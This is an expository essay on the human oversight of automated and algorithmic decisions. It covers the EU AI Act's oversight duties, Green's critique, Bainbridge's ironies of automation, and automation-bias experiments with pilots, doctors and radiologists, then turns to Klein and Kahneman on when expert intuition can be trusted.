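The AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a different approach. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit, education, policing and the courts. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

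- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

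As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. Most high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that makers need were late. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The European Union also relaxed a general duty on training. Organisations must now take measures to help staff who work with AI understand it, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough.

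### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks such rules falsely assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. The 41 policies from different countries that he surveyed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) all make this assumption. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does, some stress that officials may depart from the recommendation, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. In the experiments and field studies Green reviews, people mostly could not tell when the algorithm was wrong. They followed bad recommendations and overrode good ones, and nobody had shown that better explanations or training would reliably fix this.

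He also thinks the rules do harm. An agency can defend a faulty or unfair algorithm by pointing out that an official has the last word, then blame that official when something goes wrong. The public gets a safeguard that does not work, and the people who bought or built the algorithm escape scrutiny.

Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public, or a body that answers to it, would then review the justification and could refuse permission. Article 14 requires makers to let overseers override the system, but it does not itself require anyone to test whether the overrides improve decisions. Under Green's proposal, a court would have to run that test before adopting a risk score.

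The evidence from bail supports him for most judges, though not for the 10 percent who did better than the algorithm. His proposal can allow for them, since a court that could identify such judges would have the evidence it requires. There is less reason to be confident about the review itself, because the agency that wants the algorithm would write the case for it, and the public at a hearing may be no better at spotting a weak study than a judge is at spotting a wrong score. The proposal also covers only governments, and a bank's customers have no vote on the bank's software.

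Green and Dawes would disagree about what to do when testing shows that the human check on an algorithm does not work. Green argues that if the algorithm is unacceptable without that check, the agency should not use it. Dawes would also weigh the alternative, because the cases would go back to unaided officials, whose errors harm people too.

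## From 1983 on: people as monitors of automation

Green's evidence that officials rarely catch an algorithm's errors had an older counterpart in engineering. By the early 1980s computers were running much of the work in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, and many of the people who had done that work now monitored the computers. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this change could make their job harder, and that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator.

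Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argues that a designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator whatever was too difficult to automate. The remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection, not chosen to suit people's abilities. Usually the operator has to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't. Taking over is harder than the routine work the computer now does, because it happens only when something has already gone wrong.

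Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, describe the Boeing 737 MAX in similar terms. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, partly to reduce differences from earlier 737s, and insisted that pilots of those models needed no further training. Boeing did not tell pilots or airlines that the software existed until after a fatal crash in October 2018. In a second crash, in March 2019, the software again forced the nose down and the pilots could not recover.

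Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that the variability of human performance, which designers treat as a defect, keeps systems running when events depart from the plan. This is compatible with the evidence that formulas beat the judges they copy by being consistent. Varying one's response reduces accuracy when similar cases recur thousands of times, but it can save lives when a case is unlike anything the designer foresaw. An operator who takes over a failing plant is more likely to face such a case.

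### Fading skills and fading attention

Bainbridge also argues that skills fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make it swing around the target. After years of watching a computer do this, an experienced operator may be a beginner again, and may not be able to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the system or from their own mistakes.

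Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation.

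Sustained watching is also hard. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She relied on experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer move round a dial in steps and report an occasional double step. They missed about one in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that. "Cannot" is too strong, since they still caught most of the double steps. But Mackworth's double steps came every few minutes, whereas a serious fault in a good plant may come once in several years.

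An automatic alarm can monitor the readings, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some managers made operators write the readings in a log to keep them attentive. Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

When failures are rare, careful checking also takes many hours for each error found. Suppose an overseer checks 50 decisions a day, at two minutes each. If the system is wrong once in 100 decisions, the overseer finds an error every other day on average. If it is wrong once in 10,000, finding one error takes an average of 200 days and more than 330 hours of checking. Many people would stop looking closely long before that. Their employer would have trouble finding out, because careful and careless overseers have the same record until an error occurs.

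A more reliable system can be safer even if its overseer catches a smaller share of its errors. If a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and the overseer catches 60, 40 get through. If a better system makes 10 errors and a bored overseer catches only one, nine get through. With a tenth as many errors, more can get through only if the overseer used to catch over 90 percent. The organisation is safer with the better system, but it is now paying a person full time to catch one error instead of 60.

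### Checking a decision one could not make

Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", which she thought a worse problem than boredom. An organisation gives a decision to a computer because the computer decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the computer's decisions. The computer can apply rules faster, and to more facts at once, than anyone can follow in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear whose answer should stand when the operator and the computer disagree.

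A small calculation supports her. Suppose a computer is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and the operator on 70 percent, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the operator will be right on seven of those. An operator who knows only that the two answers differ should always accept the computer's answer, and therefore contributes nothing.

This assumes that the operator checks an answer by working it out again, but many answers are easier to check than to produce. Most people would need a while to find two numbers that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 times 97 does. Someone who is worse than the computer at finding answers may be very good at testing them. With a system that is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, overrides help only if the operator is more than nine times as likely to reject an error as a right answer. If a simple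 test catches 95 percent of the errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the right answers, the operator is 19 times as likely to reject an error, and the number of right answers rises from 900 to 950.

An overseer may find some kinds of error easier to check for than others. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and some clinics use software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The doctor can judge a marked spot within seconds, even if they would never have noticed it without the software. But to find out whether the software has missed a growth, the doctor has to search the whole bowel as if there were no software. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies only to what the software leaves unmarked.

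It also holds for most forecasts. On the day of a bail hearing, no test can show whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, so a judge who doubts a risk score can do little more than make the forecast again. The judge can still check the facts behind the score, such as whether the criminal record belongs to this defendant. Users seem to defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

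When a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, Bainbridge wanted the computer to decide by methods, and at a speed, that the person could follow, even if this was less efficient. She recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. She admitted that training was limited because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

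### The flight simulations

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, with Mark Burdick, tested how well people monitor an automated aid. They distinguished two errors that automation bias can produce. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite contradictory information. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995 began with an omission error. Its satellite navigation had failed, and for about a day the crew did not notice that the ship was drifting off course.

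Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid made mistakes, but said that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

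| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | – |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3 percent. (Skitka's text puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65 percent, but only 59 percent fits the averages.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.9 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six and only one person followed none, although they could have seen that each instruction was wrong by glancing at the gauges or the map.

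The students with the aid did better overall, by five events in 100, although the trade magazine Aviation Today (2000) saw the study as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. But they added little as monitors, since the aid was right on 88 events and they scored 88.7. They failed on about five of the events that the aid handled correctly and got right between five and six of those it got wrong.

The students estimated that the aid was right about 81 percent of the time, but the true figure was 94 percent for both announcements and instructions. Blind faith therefore does not explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks made more errors of both kinds.

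Skitka's group tried several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Adding a co-pilot made no difference to either error, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, which may have distracted them. Neither displaying "Verify" beside every instruction nor telling students that they must verify helped. Students taught beforehand about the two errors and how to avoid them followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. The AI Act takes a similar approach in asking that overseers stay aware of automation bias, but the benefit in this study was modest.

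To find out why people follow wrong advice, the group wrote scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power station. Each scenario gave the computer's recommendation and the gauge reading together, and stated how reliable each was. The bias disappeared, and people generally followed the more reliable source, though they leaned towards taking action when doing nothing seemed risky. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had stopped looking at the gauges, rather than looking at them and dismissing the readings. If so, showing contrary evidence next to the advice is more promising than trying to persuade people to trust the machine less. However, participants only read written descriptions and did not have to operate a joystick at the same time.

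Professional pilots made both kinds of errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with automation failures. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. This comparison was made after the fact, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember confirming signals that had never appeared, so an overseer's claim to have checked is weak evidence that they did.

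In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias and the related problem of complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that usually works. They found that experts and beginners were prone to both. Complacency arose mainly when other tasks competed for the person's attention, and practice did not overcome it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Skitka's training result suggests that their conclusion about instructions is slightly too pessimistic for commission errors but fits omission errors well.

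### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Over-reliance is only one way in which people and automation go wrong together. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave names to four possibilities:

- Use is a person's choice to switch automation on or off. It depends on trust, workload and risk, and it varies so much between individuals that it is hard to predict.
- Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions.
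- Disuse is neglecting automation that would help.
- Abuse is automating a job, or introducing the automation at work, without regard for what this does to the people involved.

Abuse, in which designers leave people the leftover tasks, is what Bainbridge complained about. It can also cause misuse and disuse, so an investigator who blames an operator for trusting a system too much may need to look at the job's designers. Disuse overlaps with algorithm aversion, but Parasuraman and Riley traced it largely to false alarms. If one patient in 1,000 has a condition, an alarm that catches 95 percent of cases and goes off wrongly for 5 percent of healthy patients will sound about 51 times per 1,000 patients, but only about one of those alarms will be for a patient who is ill. Nurses who learn to ignore the alarm are reacting sensibly, but they will probably ignore the one true alarm as well. Designers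 often cause this by setting the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is.

The same system can produce both failures. A hospital that lowers the alarm threshold to avoid misses will get more false alarms, and staff may stop responding. If it raises the threshold, the alarms become more believable, but staff who have come to depend on them will miss the cases that no longer trigger one.

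### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Bainbridge based the claim that skills fade on manual control, and for decades nobody had good evidence that doctors who use AI lose skill in the same way. A 2025 study from Poland seemed to provide that evidence. Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against cancer.

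In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths during colonoscopies, as part of a trial in which the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The drop of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

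Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, had not expected the result and suspected over-reliance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the software. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when such software was on. Their explanation would mean a change in attention more than a loss of skill, and a change in attention is easier to believe after only three months in people with decades of practice.

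The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, and its critics focus on other changes that could have affected the results. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed before and after, and that adjustment probably did not fully correct for this. The study also had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been working faster, or seeing different patients.

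A loss of unaided skill alone does not easily explain one of the study's figures. In the months after the software arrived, the same group of doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients when it was switched on, compared with 28.4 percent before they had it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Randomised trials suggest that such software raises the detection rate by about eight points, so the expected rate was about 36 percent. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without the software. It could have been a change in patients or pace, or worse technique, since the software can only mark what the camera shows. The data are not enough to tell which.

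Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that earlier trials may have overstated the gains from AI, because doctors in the comparison groups had lost some of their ability through exposure to it. Zhou replies that this is difficult to support without knowing which doctors in those trials had worked with AI.

A longer study from Japan points the other way. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared over 4,700 matched examinations. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), detection without the software did not decline after its introduction. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients improved, even without it, and those who had found fewer stayed about the same. The team included developers of the software, and results from one centre may not hold elsewhere, but three years is a much better test of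 lasting skill than three months.

The Japanese data may also show an omission problem. In a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), two British doctors point out that larger adenomas were found more often without the software than with it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. They suggest that the software draws attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Because patients were not randomly assigned, the group without software may have had a higher risk of cancer to begin with, despite the matching. But if the doctors are right, the detection rate, which is the usual measure of success, would hide the harm because it counts a tiny adenoma as much as a large one.

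### Doctors who received wrong advice

Researchers can test over-reliance directly by giving doctors wrong advice on purpose. In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

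| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start resemble a hospital's early experience with a good system, which staff see succeed many times before it first fails. The later error rate of 30 percent is much less typical. Errors in practice would be rarer, so they would cause less total harm but also give staff less warning.

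Advice from a language model comes with fluent explanations, which might make errors harder to spot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case, but for half of the doctors the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the reasoning at 84.9 percent in the group with sound advice and 73.3 percent in the group with planted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

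These averages cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably about twice as large. Only about 70 percent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. Because every doctor in the trial had access to AI, it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether doctors with an imperfect AI do worse than doctors with none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises, made that comparison. Wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided, while right advice made them much more accurate.

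Not every experiment has found doctors so easily misled. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), describes a study in which doctors' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13 percent when they got right advice with explanations and fell by about 21 percent when the advice was wrong. If both figures hold generally, laypeople benefit on average when the AI is right more than about 62 percent of the time. Experiments in which half the advice is wrong therefore measure how vulnerable people are to errors, but provide little evidence about the overall effect of an AI that is usually right.

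The group behind the ChatGPT-4o trial then tested a way to protect doctors from automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a rating and a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families had produced the ratings. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

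This is better than Skitka's group achieved with the word "Verify", probably because the light told doctors where to look. But part of the gain may have come from the three models' knowledge rather than the doctors' vigilance, since a red light is itself a second opinion on the diagnosis. The researchers had also planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other models to share them. Models trained on similar text may make the same natural mistakes, as Go programs did with the ring of stones, and the light would then be green for the errors doctors most need help finding.

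## 1986 to 2009: when expert intuition can be trusted

Doctors who check an AI's advice without a coloured light to show them where to look have to rely on their own sense that something is wrong. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman both studied whether people should trust such hunches. Klein started with fire commanders whose hunches had saved lives, while Kahneman started with his own hunches, which had turned out to be worthless.

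### The fire commanders

In standard 1980s models of decision making, people list their options, score each on several criteria and choose the one with the highest total. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco doubted that anyone does this at a fire, and expected commanders to save time by comparing only two options. Their paper, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), describes interviews with 26 officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about 32 difficult incidents. The interviewers identified 156 points at which the officer could have done something else. At 127 of them, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works. Officers compared options at 18 points, eight of them during a single fire, and devised a new action at the other 11. Most of the choices took less than a minute, and the officers rarely felt that they had made a decision.

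The team called its explanation the recognition-primed decision model. It has four steps:

1. The commander recognises the situation as an example of a familiar kind. Recognition brings with it a goal, the signs to watch, an expectation of what will happen next and a usual action.
2. If there is time, the commander imagines the crew carrying out that action here.
3. If nothing goes wrong in the imagined version, the commander gives the order. If something does, the commander adjusts the action or, if that fails, moves on to the next most usual one.
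4. The commander watches whether events match the expectation, and reassesses the situation if they do not.

One officer considered several options this way in under a minute. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, semi-conscious and face down, on the supports of a road sign while two of his crew held her arms and legs. The usual rescue harness fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it, saw that this would endanger her and the crew, and rejected it. He rejected a second standard strap for the same reason, and could not think of a simple enough way to adapt it. Then he remembered that the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders can fasten from behind, and ordered one. The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the slender woman slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised afterwards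 that a plain rope would have been better. The method quickly gave him a reasonable option, but he stopped looking once he found one that seemed good enough.

The fourth step explains the best-known case. An officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, with little effect. The house was becoming very hot and quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The source of the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but the researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do.

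These interviews are better evidence of how commanders experience their choices than of how good the choices were, which Klein and colleagues did not set out to judge. The researchers relied on the officers' memories, sometimes had to suggest the alternative option themselves, and never formally checked whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. They presented the model as a hypothesis.

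One fire showed how much the skill depended on experience. When an oil tank ruptured and ignited at a rural pumping station, the local chiefs had never seen anything like it. They argued over options for two days, then spent a third day just planning. The fire took a week to contain, largely with the help of consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw immediately what to do.

### The neonatal nurses

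In the early 1990s Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used a version of Klein's interview method to find out how nurses in neonatal intensive care sensed an infection before blood tests showed it. They took each nurse back through particular cases, asking what she had noticed at each point. According to Kahneman and Klein, some of the cues the nurses described had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall later confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and helped turn them into a training programme for new staff.

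Militello (1995) gives examples of such cues in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, based on interviews with 19 nurses about a dangerous bowel disease of premature babies. Its early signs include a swelling abdomen, milk left in the stomach, traces of blood in the stool, a change of colour, less movement and more frequent pauses in breathing. Any of these can also appear in babies without the disease, and the textbooks mostly listed them without separating early signs from late ones.

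The nurses looked for combinations of signs and for changes over time. One or two early signs in the gut made them mildly suspicious, and they checked the chart for another explanation. Two or more, together with signs of infection, usually led them to alert a doctor or the charge nurse so that feeding could stop. They treated a hard or discoloured abdomen as an emergency.

Written down like this, the nurses' intuition is nearly a formula that a hospital could test. Militello wanted electronic charts to highlight changes such as an increase in girth. She was surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five newer ones, and suggested that two years of nursing might be enough to learn the pattern, though five newer nurses are too few to be sure.

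Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Residents did better when they first read a list of the features visible in the picture, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than when they worked in their usual way.

The interviews could not show how often the nurses' hunches were right. Militello asked for a case in which the nurse had been wrong and one she had missed, but remembered cases do not give a success rate. A Mayo Clinic study later found that hospital nurses' worry predicted which patients would deteriorate within 24 hours, as Healthcare Purchasing News reported in *The fifth vital sign* (2019). That makes worry a useful input, though it may still be less accurate than a score.

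### Kahneman's officer candidates

In 1955 Kahneman was serving in a psychological research unit of the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and was convinced that he could predict how the candidate would do in training and in combat. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he remained just as convinced about individual candidates. He later called such unjustified confidence the illusion of validity. Reading Meehl's book during the same period helped him understand what had happened.

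Confidence misleads because it tends to come from how well the pieces of evidence agree, regardless of their quality. If a candidate speaks firmly in the interview and takes charge in the field test, the assessor feels surer because the two observations support each other. But both may reflect the same talkativeness, which may have nothing to do with leading soldiers. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90 percent confident in a prediction are typically right about 70 percent of the time.

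### The joint paper of 2009

Klein's field, naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people at work. Kahneman's, known as heuristics and biases, studies the mental shortcuts that lead people into error, mostly through experiments. The two men spent several years working out where they disagreed, and Kahneman and Klein reported in 2009 that they mostly did not. Intuition is recognition, and a judge's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

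- The environment offers valid cues, meaning stable links between things a person could notice and what happens next.
- The person has had a real chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

A building about to collapse probably gives some sign of it, and an experienced fire commander has seen many burning buildings. Probably no public information reliably predicts a share price, since traders would already have acted on it, so twenty years of trading cannot teach anyone to recognise a winning share. Stuart Dreyfus (2014), in *System 0*, rejects the idea that expert intuition is pattern recognition, but he too thinks that people acquire it only if they learn how well they performed.

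Intuitions feel the same to people who lack skill as they do to experts. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning, and ignoring how sure the person feels.

The psychologist James Shanteau had reached similar conclusions in 1992 by sorting professions according to the evidence on their experienced members.

| Performed well | Performed well in some tasks and poorly in others | Performed poorly |
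|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |

Shanteau attributed the difference to the tasks. Experts did well where outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and the things they judged did not change. Most people in the last column predict what other people will do, and several of their professions also appear in the studies that Meehl and his successors reviewed.

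Kahneman and Klein think political forecasting fails the first condition. Over some 15 years of research, Philip Tetlock found that long-term forecasts by highly educated specialists were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argue that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could say how.

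In some environments, people learn the wrong lessons from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls these environments wicked. His main example is an early twentieth-century physician who correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

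The middle column of the table illustrates what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, which they think is the norm. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at detecting fraud. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will prosper but not whether its shares are cheap. Neither the professionals nor the people who rely on them can easily see where the skill ends. Klein emphasised experts who recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Kahneman emphasised professionals who get good feedback on short-term judgements and carry their confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is late and ambiguous.

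The two conditions are useful only if someone can check them in advance, and the account is weak on this point. Kahneman and Klein infer from the specialists' consistent failure that long-term political forecasting is impossible, but people can also fail because they have not learned cues that exist. A formula can help distinguish these explanations. If it predicts well from the recorded facts, those facts contain useful cues. Goldberg's psychiatric profiles held real but weak cues, which may be why practice with feedback did not make anyone as accurate as his rule. A formula that predicts badly is weaker evidence, because there may be useful cues that nobody has recorded, as with the neonatal nurses before Crandall's interviews.

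### Where algorithms win

Kahneman and Klein do not think that the studies in Meehl's tradition prove experts inept. The formulas in those studies were often wrong too, and no study had found clinicians missing a strong, simple cue that the formula used. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do significantly better than people when validity is either very low or very high. When it is very low, statistical analysis can find weak cues that people overlook, and a formula applies them consistently. When it is very high, people know what to do but occasionally lose concentration, which is why airports run automatic trains.

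Chess does not fit this account well. It is the account's standard example of a regular environment in which players can learn from practice, and grandmasters' intuition is as skilled as any. Yet chess programs were already stronger by 2009, and lapses of attention were only a small part of the reason. An intuition can therefore meet both conditions and still be less accurate than a program. An organisation can use the conditions to judge whether an expert's hunch has any value, but it has to compare the expert's record with the aid's to know which is more accurate.

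Klein's side insisted that algorithms have demanding requirements of their own, and Kahneman agreed. The two list five:

1. confidence that the list of variables is adequate;
2. an outcome that people can measure reliably;
3. a body of similar past cases;
4. benefits that justify the cost;
5. a low risk that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete.

Personal loans meet the conditions for using an algorithm well. Lenders have many similar past cases and know who repaid, and Kahneman and Klein say algorithms make these decisions more quickly, cheaply and fairly. A fire commander's choices fail at least the third condition, because no two incidents are alike enough to count as the same case. In the case of Hart's patient, the fluid protocol fell short of the first condition because it made no allowance for her kidneys.

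Even where an algorithm replaces human judgement, Kahneman and Klein want people to monitor how it performs and whether its environment has changed. A person can do both from records of many cases, without an intuition about any single one. Kahneman and Klein also note that supervisors become passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, citing experiments on automation bias by Skitka and her colleagues.

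Despite their agreement, Kahneman tended to see resistance to algorithms as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw it as a reason for scepticism about formal methods. In an introduction to Klein on the website Edge, Kahneman wrote that they still disagreed on many things and that Klein was "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition".

### The overseer's chance to learn

People who oversee a program can have fractionated expertise too. A radiologist may have read 50,000 scans with good feedback but have seen very few of the program's mistakes. The two conditions therefore apply separately to reading scans and to overseeing the program.

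Suppose an aid is wrong on 20 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer learns the true outcome of one case in ten, selected at random. On average, the reviewer will see about 98 outcomes that confirm the aid was right and two that show it was wrong. About one reviewer in eight will learn of no errors at all.

Two examples are enough to learn from only if the errors share an obvious feature, such as a dialysis catheter. At this rate, the reviewer would need 25,000 cases to see 50 errors, or about two years at 50 cases every working day, and the supplier may well have replaced the program by then. The reviewer also would not know how reliable the aid is, because two errors in 100 known outcomes are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 percent. At 7 percent, overrides do more good than harm if the reviewer is more than about 13 times as likely to reject an error as a right answer,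 while at 0.2 percent the reviewer would have to be about 500 times as likely.

The reviewer's own overrides provide more information, but most of it shows that the aid was right. The fairly skilled overseer from the earlier arithmetic, who rejects 60 percent of errors and 10 percent of right answers, would override the aid in 110 of these 1,000 cases. The aid would have been right in about ten of the 11 whose outcomes become known. This overseer could soon improve by overriding less often, without learning which cases to override.

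The outcomes people see are rarely a random sample. A sepsis alert leads to a blood test, so a nurse discovers false alarms within hours, but a patient whom the system missed may fall ill days later on another ward. Because she doesn't see the cases it missed, she may distrust the system for the wrong reason. The feedback can also be wicked in Hogarth's sense. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a false alert and the patient stays well, the alert seems to have been right. If a hospital treats the reviewer's signed diagnosis as correct, then whenever the reviewer accepts an error by the aid, the hospital records it as a success.

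Better feedback could change much of this, but the organisation would have to provide it. Twenty reviewers with 1,000 cases each would encounter 400 errors between them, enough to reveal a pattern that no reviewer could see alone. Checking cases at random would find one error in every 50, whereas checking the overrides of the overseer above would find one in about nine. But overrides contain only the errors that somebody already suspected, so the organisation also needs a random sample.

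It could then build practice sets that mix the known errors with correct answers, and tell reviewers after each case whether the aid was right. Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, recommends strengthening intuition in this general way, by broadening people's experience instead of teaching them to analyse options. An afternoon of practice could contain more of the aid's errors than a reviewer would otherwise learn about in years. Reviewers would have to know that errors are much rarer in real work, or they would start to suspect errors where there are none.

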